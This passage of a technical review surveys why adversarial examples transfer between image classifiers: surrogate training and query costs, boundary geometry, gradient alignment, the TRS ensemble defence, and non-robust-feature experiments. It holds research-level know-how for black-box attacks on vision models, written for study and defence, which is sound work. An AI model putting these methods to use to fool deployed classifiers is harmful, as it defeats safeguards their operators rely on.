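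Changing the queries can break the link. Juuti and colleagues compared four surrogates of the traffic-sign classifier, trained on its labels.

| Queries used to train the surrogate | Total queries | Agreement on test images | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural seeds only | 430 | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| Original substitute-model attack | 110,880 | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Steps towards random classes | 110,880 | 47.6% | 84.8% |
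| Random shifts in colour | 110,880 | 62.5% | 27.5% |

A surrogate that agrees more often with the target does not always produce attacks that transfer better. Targeted attacks from the surrogate with the highest agreement succeeded a third as often as those from the surrogate with the second-highest, and less often than those from the surrogate with the lowest. Papernot and colleagues found a smaller mismatch between accuracy and transfer on MNIST, where tripling the step size $\lambda$ changed the surrogate's accuracy by no more than 3% but cut its transfer rate at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ from 22.4% to 10.8%.

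For example, suppose a target with two-dimensional inputs returns A when $x_2 > 0$ and B otherwise, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign in all natural data. A surrogate with a tilted boundary returns A when $4x_1 + 3x_2 > 0$. It agrees with the target on every natural input, so its fidelity is 100%. A surrogate with a shifted boundary returns A when $x_2 > 0.5$. If 10% of the data have $x_2$ between 0 and 0.5, its fidelity is 90%.

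The attacker wants to change the target's label at $(0.5, 1)$ and has an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.2. The target's boundary is 1 away.

- The tilted surrogate's gradient sends the input to $(-0.46, 0.28)$. This crosses the surrogate's own boundary, but the target still returns A.
- The shifted surrogate's gradient sends it to $(0.5, -0.2)$, where the target returns B.

The cosine between the surrogate's normal and the target's is 0.6 for the tilted surrogate and 1 for the shifted one. Test images cannot reveal the tilt, just as they could not reveal the missing weight in the earlier subspace example. A single query at $(1, -1)$ reveals it, because the target returns B there and the tilted surrogate returns A.

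This probably explains the traffic-sign results. Shifting an image's colours produces another plausible photograph, which helps the surrogate agree with the target on photographs. Steps along the surrogate's gradient produce images that no longer look like natural photographs, changed in the directions that an attack will later use. Training on the target's labels for these images corrects the surrogate in those directions.

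Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the surrogate's and the target's loss gradients, pixel by pixel, over the MNIST test set. The signs matched more often than chance in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and the matches became more frequent with each round of queries. Surrogates with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels where the signs usually matched.

### Surrogates that need no queries

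An attacker can also train a surrogate on public data, or download one, without contacting the target before the attack. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images. With FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, at least 49% of the adversarial examples transferred between any two neural networks, and over 94% between any two logistic regressions. The logistic regression figure is close to the 96.2% that the linear surrogate achieved against Amazon after 800 queries. There, the queries mainly saved the attacker from collecting thousands of labelled digits.

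Distillation can turn several public models into one surrogate by training a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of larger "teachers". In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) used two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, as teachers and attacked a third, GoogLeNet, which they did not query during training. The table gives the share of altered test images that GoogLeNet misclassified.

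| Surrogate | FGSM | PGD | Time for 10,000 PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 93% | 70 s |
| DenseNet-161 | 76% | 91% | 140 s |
| Both teachers together | 77% | 96% | 201 s |
| Student, alternating between teachers | 86% | 95% | 33 s |

The student's main advantage was speed. Its lead under FGSM disappeared under PGD. In plots of the boundaries around one image, the student's boundary nearly coincided with GoogLeNet's very close to the image, but further out, its region for the correct class was much smaller than the teachers'. This suggests that an attack with many steps soon moved into areas where the student approximated the teachers poorly.

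These rates are high partly because the changes to the images were large, about 24 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, three times the limit of 8 that Shi and colleagues used. Pradhan and colleagues also chose which students to report by their success against GoogLeNet, which an attacker without queries could not do. Their results are further evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to transfer. With a lower learning rate, the same kind of student was more accurate on test images (90%, up from 87%), but its PGD success rate fell from 95% to 88%.

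### When querying is worth the cost

Queries add little if the attacker already has good public data for the same task. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They first trained a ResNet on ImageNet's public labels, without any queries. Its fidelity was 95.1% by a lenient measure that allows five guesses per image. Training on the target's scores for the same 1.3 million images raised fidelity to 96.2%.

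Querying the target can also cost more than paying people to label the data. Shafran and colleagues estimate that human labels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,400. An attack that generates its own inputs and makes 20 million queries is therefore cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. At the online prices that Chandrasekaran and colleagues list, those queries would cost $2,000 from Amazon and $10,000 from Microsoft. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images could pay up to $0.80 per query before human labelling became cheaper.

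Long runs of synthetic queries are also easy to notice. Juuti and colleagues built a detector that checks whether the distances between a client's queries follow the bell-shaped distribution typical of normal use. It caught every earlier extraction attack they tried, with no false alarms.

Querying makes more sense when the target's classes or training data are private, so no public model performs the same task. It also helps with targeted attacks. Against the traffic-sign classifier, the success rate of targeted attacks was 17% with 430 labelled photographs and rose to 85% only after more than 110,000 queries. More queries could add little to untargeted attacks, which already succeeded 91% of the time with a surrogate trained on only 215 photographs.

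Whether a surrogate saves queries also depends on the number of images to attack, because the attacker trains it only once. If a direct label-only attack takes 500 queries per image and training a surrogate takes 6,400, the surrogate requires fewer queries in total for 13 or more images, provided that its attacks transfer reliably. For a single image, the direct attack takes fewer queries, and the target's answer confirms that it succeeded.

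## Why a perturbation that crosses one boundary often crosses another

A surrogate saves queries only if the changes that fool it also fool the target. Treating both models' boundaries as flat explains much of when this happens. Real boundaries curve, which sometimes makes transfer easier than this approximation predicts.

### Two flat boundaries

Suppose that the surrogate and the target are both linear and that their boundary normals meet at an angle $\theta$. The attacker moves the input a distance $t$ along the surrogate's normal. Only the part of this step that points along the target's normal, $t\cos\theta$, brings the input closer to the target's boundary. If that boundary is a distance $m$ away, the step reaches it when

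$$t = \frac{m}{\cos\theta}.$$

At 60° the step must be twice $m$, and at 90° no step reaches the boundary. In the earlier example of the tilted surrogate, the cosine was 0.6 and the target's boundary was 1 away, so the attack needed a step of 1.67 and failed with a budget of 1.2.

The formula does not include the distance to the surrogate's own boundary, so an attacker who stops just past that boundary may not have gone far enough to fool the target. A perturbation that uses the full budget $\varepsilon$ fools the target whenever $\cos\theta$ is greater than $m/\varepsilon$, which fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that larger perturbations transferred much better.

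In many dimensions, a perturbation can cross the target model's boundary even if its cosine with the boundary's normal is small. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.1 is about 39 times that. HopSkipJump found boundary points at a median $\ell_2$ distance of 0.8 from ImageNet photographs. If the target's boundary is flat and that close, an attack with a cosine of 0.1 needs a step of length 8 to reach it, while a random direction with a cosine of typical size would need a step of about 310. The common $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows $\ell_2$ changes of up to 12.2.

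### Counting the directions that transfer

A model usually has many adversarial directions at each input. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many of them two models share. They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another, each with an $\ell_2$ length of at most $\varepsilon$ and each raising the surrogate's loss by at least $\gamma$. If the loss is linear with gradient $g$, the best possible step raises it by $\varepsilon\|g\|$. Each perturbation must therefore achieve at least a share

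$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\|g\|}$$

of the best possible increase. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) In $d$ dimensions, the largest possible number of such perturbations is

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, d\right).$$

This follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared cosines between $g$ and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and each must be at least $\alpha^2$, so the set has at most $1/\alpha^2$ directions. The attacker can reach that number by rotating the set until $g$ makes the same angle with every direction in it. If a fifth of the best possible increase is enough to change the label, there are 25 such directions. Doubling the budget quadruples the number, up to a maximum of $d$.

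Tramèr and colleagues applied this, with a budget of 5, to a pair of dense (fully connected) MNIST networks and a pair of convolutional ones.

| Average per image, or share | Dense networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the surrogate | 44.3 | 15.2 |
| Directions that also fool the target | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| Random mixtures of directions that fool the surrogate | 99% | 80% |
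| Random mixtures of directions that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

Dense networks shared more than half of their adversarial directions, while convolutional networks shared about one in seven. Mixtures of these directions transferred better than the individual directions. This makes sense if the mixtures had positive weights, because such a mixture points closer to the gradient than most of the directions in it.

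The same study also provides evidence that very small perturbations transfer badly. Another search covered only the region around each image where the surrogate is exactly linear. It can find smaller adversarial changes than a gradient step, but only 17% of them transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient step. For 70% of the images, none of the perturbations that fooled the surrogate fooled the target.

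### How far apart the boundaries lie

To compare boundaries directly, Tramèr and colleagues moved away from each test input in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test input of another class, and towards a random input of another class. In each direction, they recorded the distance at which each model's label changed. The difference between two models' distances is the gap between their boundaries in that direction. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM, also linear here) and a neural network, trained on MNIST and on DREBIN, a collection of harmless and malicious Android apps.

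For most pairs of models, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary in all three directions. Between two neural networks on MNIST, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap was 0.32. In an average case, a change of about 1.96 would therefore cross both boundaries, and the attack made changes of length 5. The SVM was an exception when used as the surrogate. Its gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, probably because it combines ten separate classifiers that each pick out one digit.

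When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew from 0.32 to 0.63, but the total of 2.27 was still well within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training leaves the boundary roughly where it was and mainly makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. Newer measurements show that this is not true of adversarial training in general.

### A shared direction, and a task without one

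Tramèr and colleagues tested whether any two accurate but fragile models share adversarial examples. They used a perturbation that does not depend on any model. It shifts each image towards the other class along the line between the average images of the two classes. They trained four models to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7 and applied shifts of length 4.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
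|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Dense network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

On DREBIN, shifts that altered fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average cut a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a dense network's to 72%.

They also prove that the shift must fool the model on some inputs if two conditions hold. First, the model's last layer must weight its internal features partly in the direction that separates the class averages. Second, the shift in pixels must produce a similar shift in those features. However, the proof incorrectly limits the remaining part of the weight vector to $1-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the cosine between the weights and the direction separating the averages. The correct limit is $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$, which is 0.87 rather than 0.5 when $\Delta = 0.5$, so the second condition needs to be stricter. The measured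 losses of accuracy do not depend on the proof.

Researchers designed a task on which attacks don't transfer between models as expected. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels in the centre of each image, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so that the sign of their product identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute this product, but a linear model can't, so it classifies by the digit's shape instead.

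Both models were still easy to fool, but with different changes. Reversing the sign of one of the two pixels reversed the product's sign and fooled the quadratic model, but barely changed the linear model's output. An ordinary gradient attack on the linear model had no effect on the quadratic one. To fool both models, an attacker had to combine the two perturbations. Accurate, fragile models therefore share adversarial examples only if they rely on some of the same features.

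### Boundary distance in many dimensions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) argue in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that the 2017 study's counts of perpendicular directions have a technical problem. After choosing perpendicular directions, Tramèr and colleagues clipped the altered images to valid pixel values, which changes the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular.

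The dense surrogate's average of 44 directions also seems too high, since by the formula for $k$, a flat boundary at the average distance of 1.64 would allow only nine perpendicular directions within a budget of 5. Clipping may explain part of the difference. The average also includes some very vulnerable images, with more than 200 directions each.

Paiton and colleagues avoided clipping by enforcing the pixel limits during the search. They first looked for the shortest change that reaches the boundary, then for the shortest change perpendicular to the first, and so on. They found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images.

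A change of length 0.25 along the first direction reduced the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50 from 95.3% to 1.9%, and a change of the same length along the tenth direction still reduced it to 10.5%. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and it usually stayed short in random directions between them. The adversarial region near an image is therefore broad, so there are many directions in which a perturbation aimed at one model can also cross another model's boundary.

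Flat boundaries cannot produce this result. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundaries around an image, so a search that always takes the nearest one finds at most nine directions. Any further direction is parallel to all nine boundaries and never meets them. Results with random noise are also evidence against flat boundaries, because the noise reached ResNet-50's boundary on ImageNet at an average distance of about 49, much less than the 310 calculated for a flat boundary.

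In networks with smooth activation functions, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others at every boundary point examined. It curved more in the adversarial directions than in randomly chosen ones.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it further away. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was still 79.9% accurate after a change of length 0.25 along the nearest direction. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy on ordinary images did. These results contradict the 2017 conclusion that adversarial training hardly moves the boundary, which was based on an early version of the method tested on small MNIST networks. But Paiton and colleagues studied one model at a time, so they did not measure how much of the broad region two models share.

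### Three quantities that affect transfer

Curved boundaries do not have a single angle between them, but the models' loss gradients can take the place of the normals. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, calculated how much an attack on the surrogate raises the target's loss. They treated the loss as linear within the budget. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, and the target's loss rises by

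$$\Delta L = \varepsilon\, \|\nabla L\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would get $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|$. For a gradient of length 4, a budget of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.3, the full-access attack raises the loss by 2 and the transferred attack by 0.6.

The formula contains the first two of the quantities that Demontis and colleagues use to explain transfer:

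- The size of the target's gradient determines how vulnerable the target is to any attack, whichever surrogate the attacker uses.
- Gradient alignment, $\cos\theta$, is the share of the full-access loss increase that the transferred attack achieves.
- Loss variability is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attacked input when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of data. If it is high, the attack may exploit an accident of one surrogate's training.

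Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so alignment depends on how often the signs of the source and target gradients match. If all components of the target's gradient have the same size and 55% of the signs match, the transferred attack raises the target's loss through 55% of the pixels and lowers it through the other 45%, achieving 10% of the increase possible with full access to the target.

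Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST images of 8s and 9s, training the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of model. For all five types whose gradients they could compute, the simpler version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under a full-access attack. Attacks built on surrogates with less variable losses transferred better on average, which favours simpler surrogates. When the gradients of two models were more closely aligned, attacks transferred between them tended to do more of the damage that a full-access attack would. Tests on DREBIN gave similar results.

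None of the three quantities is a complete measure. The size of the gradient is comparable only between models of the same type, because it does not show how much the loss must rise before the label changes. One logistic regression had the largest gradients in the MNIST test but was not the most vulnerable model. Computing gradient alignment requires the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have. Alignment also describes only the starting point, and an attack with many steps soon moves away from it. This is probably why the student surrogate of Pradhan and colleagues lost its lead under PGD.

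### Changing the alignment on purpose

A correlation between gradient alignment and transfer could have another cause, such as similar training data. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports an experiment that changed the alignment directly, using 16 pairs of small convolutional networks trained on MNIST. In eight pairs, training pushed the two networks' gradients to be parallel, and in the other eight it pushed them to be perpendicular. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones, so alignment has a large effect on transfer.

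Pairs of existing models show a similar pattern. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an input different classifiers are sensitive to. Unless both classifiers had been adversarially trained, the similarity was close to zero and transfer was weak. When both had been, similarity and transfer were higher, and plain PGD transferred about as well as the strongest specialised attack in the study.

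Average gradient alignment can still be a misleading guide to transfer. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models wired like a fly's visual system with six convolutional networks. Convolutional networks of the same size had an average gradient cosine of −0.08, yet half of the attacks at a fixed perturbation budget transferred between them. The fly models had a higher average cosine, 0.14, and a transfer rate of 61%. When perturbations were only just large enough to fool the surrogate, the convolutional networks had the higher transfer rate, 29% compared with 15% for the fly models.

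The results for convolutional networks come from only two networks of each of three sizes. An average cosine near zero can result from some inputs having well-aligned gradients and others having opposed ones. Even so, the reversal shows that gradient cosines do not predict transfer unless the distance to each boundary is also known.

### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

Two boundaries can be perpendicular at almost every point and still lie very close together. For example, two sawtooth lines with tiny teeth can run along the same straight line, with one sloping up at 45° wherever the other slopes down at 45°. Their normals are perpendicular, but the lines are never further apart than the height of a tooth. A calculation that treats the boundaries as flat predicts no transfer, but a step along either normal soon crosses both lines.

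*TRS* (2021) rules out such cases by assuming that both models are smooth. A model is $\beta$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $r$ changes its loss gradient by at most $\beta r$. If $\beta$ is small, the gradient at nearby inputs is close to the gradient at the original input. The sawtooth models are $\beta$-smooth only for a large $\beta$, because their gradients turn by 90° from one side of a tooth to the other.

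The study proves an upper limit on transfer for targeted attacks under an $\ell_2$ budget:

$$P(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the two models' average losses on ordinary data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen class before the attack. $B$ is the maximum length of either model's gradient, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest cosine between the two gradients at any input. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

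The square root comes from the angle between the two models' gradients. The best direction for a perturbation that must work on both models is halfway between the gradients, so its cosine with at least one gradient is no more than $\sqrt{(1+S_{\max})/2}$. For perpendicular gradients this bound is 0.71, so crossing two perpendicular flat boundaries at the same distance takes a perturbation only 1.41 times as long as crossing one.

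Suppose that $\varepsilon = 1$, $B = 2$, $\ell_{\min} = 5$ and both average losses are 0.05.

| Largest gradient cosine | Smoothness $\beta$ | Upper limit on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 0 | 1.5 | None (the formula gives 117%) |

Perpendicular gradients halve the bound when the models are smooth, but provide no guarantee when they are rough. The bound is hard to apply to real networks because a single input where the gradients are parallel makes $S_{\max}$ equal to 1. It must also exclude inputs already in the chosen class, since their loss for that class is close to zero.

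The study also gives a lower limit on transfer, which is less useful. Suppose that the attack always fools the surrogate and that neither model errs on ordinary inputs. Let $a$ be the shortest step that any input needs to reach the chosen class on the surrogate, and $b$ the longest that any input needs on the target, both estimated from the gradients and corrected for smoothness. With $S_{\min}$ as the smallest gradient cosine and a budget larger than $b$, the limit simplifies to

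$$P(\text{transfer}) \ge \frac{a - b - \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2S_{\min}}}{\varepsilon - b}.$$

For two identical models, $a$ cannot be larger than $b$, so the guaranteed transfer rate is zero or negative even though every attack transfers. The guaranteed rate is positive only if every input is further from the surrogate's boundary than any input is from the target's. With $a = 3$, $b = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 4$, a positive rate also requires the cosine between the two models' gradients to be above 0.875 at every input. Closer gradient alignment raises the guaranteed rate, but the formula can't explain the high transfer rates between ordinary models.

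### An ensemble trained to limit transfer

The upper bound suggests a defence that combines several models whose weaknesses differ. If an attack on one member rarely transfers to the others, their combined answer should be harder to change. *TRS* trains the members together and adds two penalties to the usual loss. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between two members' gradients, because minimising the plain cosine would push the gradients towards opposite directions instead of making them perpendicular. The second penalises large gradients at the worst point that a PGD search finds near each training image, which encourages smoothness around the image as well as at it.

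The table shows the accuracy of different ensembles when the attacker has full access to every member.

| Training method | MNIST, FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | MNIST, PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | CIFAR-10, FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | CIFAR-10, PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine penalty only | 66.2% | 0.0% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty and short gradients at the image | 91.2% | 73.4% | 35.8% | 15.7% |
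| Full *TRS* method | 95.6% | 93.0% | 44.2% | 50.5% |
| DVERGE, an earlier ensemble defence | 95.8% | 69.2% | 63.8% | 37.1% |

The cosine penalty alone gave some protection against FGSM but none against PGD. A likely reason is that making the gradients perpendicular at the original image doesn't restrict them at the points PGD reaches a few steps later.

This attacker can also target all the members at once. For $N$ perpendicular gradients of equal length, the best shared direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with each of them. Fooling three members whose flat boundaries are equally far away therefore takes a change only 1.73 times as long as fooling one does. Perpendicular gradients are more useful against an attacker who sees only one member and follows its gradient.

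The full method also did well against attacks prepared on other ensembles, where each image had to withstand 18 attempts. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, accuracy stayed above 85%, compared with 20.2% for the next-best defence. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.06$, it was just over 25%, while every other defence scored below 6%.

Lower transfer is only part of the reason for these gains. Shorter gradients also make each member harder to fool by itself, and in the experiments the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more than the cosine penalty. The protection is limited on colour images. A full-access PGD attack on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to 15.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, about 5 levels on the 8-bit pixel scale.

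### Transfer between models with dissimilar boundaries

Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), object that similar boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because attacks also transfer from inaccurate surrogates. In the MetaMind experiment, for example, attacks transferred from the surrogate that started from trackpad drawings, even though it misclassified a third of ordinary digits and so its boundaries cannot have matched the target's everywhere.

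One proposed model shows how a perturbation can cross two classifiers' boundaries. In it, all natural data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and each classifier is the product of two functions. The first separates the classes on the surface, possibly badly. The second is positive near the surface and negative beyond a fixed distance, so moving an input far enough off the surface reverses the classifier's answer. If the surrogate and an accurate target share the second function, any adversarial example for the surrogate also changes the target's answer, provided it starts from an input the surrogate has learned to classify, rightly or wrongly.

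However, the proof assumes that the two models have the same boundary off the surface, where the attack crosses it. The theory also overestimates the effect of random noise. When the surface has few dimensions compared with the input space, nearly all of a random step leads off it, so noise should fool the classifier almost as easily as a carefully chosen change. But in the split-MNIST experiment, noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes of the same size. When Chen and Liu replace their classifiers with ReLU networks that approximate them, the proof no longer guarantees transfer, only that the target becomes less confident or changes its answer.

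A simpler answer is that, for an attack to transfer, the boundaries need to be close only along its path. Accuracy and fidelity measure agreement on ordinary images, and two models can disagree on many of these yet respond to the same small changes. The shifted surrogate in the previous section misclassified 10% of the data but had exactly the right normal. In the task with altered centre pixels, both models were accurate, but attacks did not transfer between them.

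Transfer is harder to explain when the models' gradients look unrelated. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that different image classifiers had almost perpendicular gradients, with cosines close to zero for most images. Yet the boundaries of all the models lined up well when plotted in a plane containing one model's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. Both findings can hold because a cosine near zero may still be far above what random directions would give, and because a gradient at one point does not determine where a curved boundary lies further away. The plot helps explain untargeted transfer, but it covers only two directions and does not show that the boundaries match elsewhere.

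Random forests, which combine many decision trees, show transfer between dissimilar models more clearly. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its boundary consists of steps and has no useful gradient. In the MNIST experiments of Demontis and colleagues, attacks made on most other models fooled random forests with small changes. In one tree, the label depended on whether a pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, an attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it will probably cross such a threshold somewhere in each tree. On DREBIN, where attacks could add at most 30 features, random forests were much more robust. The attacks on the digits therefore succeeded partly because the forest was so fragile, and the models did not have to be very similar.

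Adversarial examples can also transfer better from one model to another than the reverse, although the cosine between the two models' gradients is the same both ways. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) finds that adversarial directions generally transfer more easily to a model with a simpler boundary than to one with a more complicated boundary. It also proves that shared adversarial directions exist for large classes of two-layer ReLU networks, and gives examples of linear classifiers whose adversarial directions do not transfer.

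Some adversarial directions work across many images as well as many models. Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, learned a common set of adversarial directions for a whole dataset, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The directions learned on one network also worked on others. The set from an adversarially trained network included the directions from a normally trained one. Liu and Canu take this as a sign that the directions come from the data, which would explain why networks trained separately on the same task share them.

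## Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Attacks transfer when two models respond to the same small changes. Geometry describes this agreement but does not explain why it arises between networks with different starting weights and often different architectures. One explanation is that the training data contain faint patterns that predict the label, which accurate networks tend to learn. Another is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and similar data lead them to do so in similar ways.

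### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed the explanation based on data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. In a two-class problem with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

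$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change that the perturbation budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but a small perturbation can destroy or reverse the correlation.

Suppose a fixed pattern assigns a plus or minus sign to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Every image of one class has 0.01 times this pattern added to it, and every image of the other class has the same amount subtracted. Multiplying each pixel value by its sign and adding the results gives a total that is 30.7 higher for the first class, and 30.7 lower for the second, than it would be without the pattern. If the pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total has a standard deviation of only 13.9, so its sign identifies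 the class nearly 99% of the time. Changing each pixel value by 0.02 reverses the pattern, and a person would not notice the pattern or the change.

Ordinary training rewards any feature that improves accuracy, whether or not people can see it. If such features are common in real images, separately trained networks will learn many of the same ones, and reversing a shared feature will fool all of them.

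### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns of this kind. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ran a targeted PGD attack on every training image, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, or about two steps per pixel value on the 8-bit scale. They labelled each altered image with the attack's target class, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "deer". They then trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

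They chose the target classes either at random or by always taking the next class in the list. They also repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, using a budget of 3.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
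| Altered images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Using the next class as the label makes the test stricter. Every cat is then labeled "deer", so a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. The new classifier could reach 43.7% accuracy only by learning from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also predict the class of unaltered images.

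The results with random targets are harder to interpret because robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy, as Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage*. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain this leakage using a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can change by 0.1. If the labels are random, images labelled "cat" are half cats at 1.1 and half dogs at −0.9, so the feature averages 0.1, which is a weak but correct clue. If every cat is labelled "dog" instead, the feature is 0.9 for images labelled "dog", so a model learns the wrong rule from it. Leakage of this kind therefore cannot explain the 43.7%.

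Eric Wallace raised a different objection, that the new classifier was only copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network is not copying weights. The new network might be copying the old one's features, but those would help on real images only if they were useful there. If so, the objection and the theory describe the same process.

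Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.25, a network trained in the ordinary way had 48.2% accuracy if it was trained on the rebuilt images and 4.5% if it was trained on the originals. Changing only the data made the network less vulnerable, which is further evidence that the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

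### Attacks built not to transfer

To connect non-robust features with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with ResNet-50. When the same architectures had ordinary training instead, ResNet-50's attacks more often fooled those that had learned more from the relabelled images. However, five architectures and one surrogate are a small sample, and general similarity to ResNet-50 could produce the same trend. A useful pattern in the data also causes transfer only between models that can both compute it, as in the earlier task with two altered pixels.

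*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provided stronger evidence by building attacks that do not transfer. Each step of its modified PGD pushes the attacked network towards the target class and ten other networks towards the true class. Nakkiran then tested the attacks on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

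| Measure | Ordinary PGD | Attack built not to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network returns the target class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network returns the target class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on relabelled attacks | 23.7% | 2.5% |

A new classifier trained on examples from the attack that didn't transfer learned nothing useful. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples are bugs in one particular model. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, said they had never claimed otherwise, and noted that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

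Nakkiran also created a task with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The images are almost entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value. But a ResNet-18 trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, before it had memorised those labels. Overfitting can therefore make a network vulnerable even when the data have no non-robust features.

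### How many attacks use shared features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how often ordinary PGD exploits the data's features and how often it exploits a weakness of one model. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with different random starting weights and measured how far an attack moved the average output of these four, relative to the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A value near 0 means the attack hardly affected the other networks.

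The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.1. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

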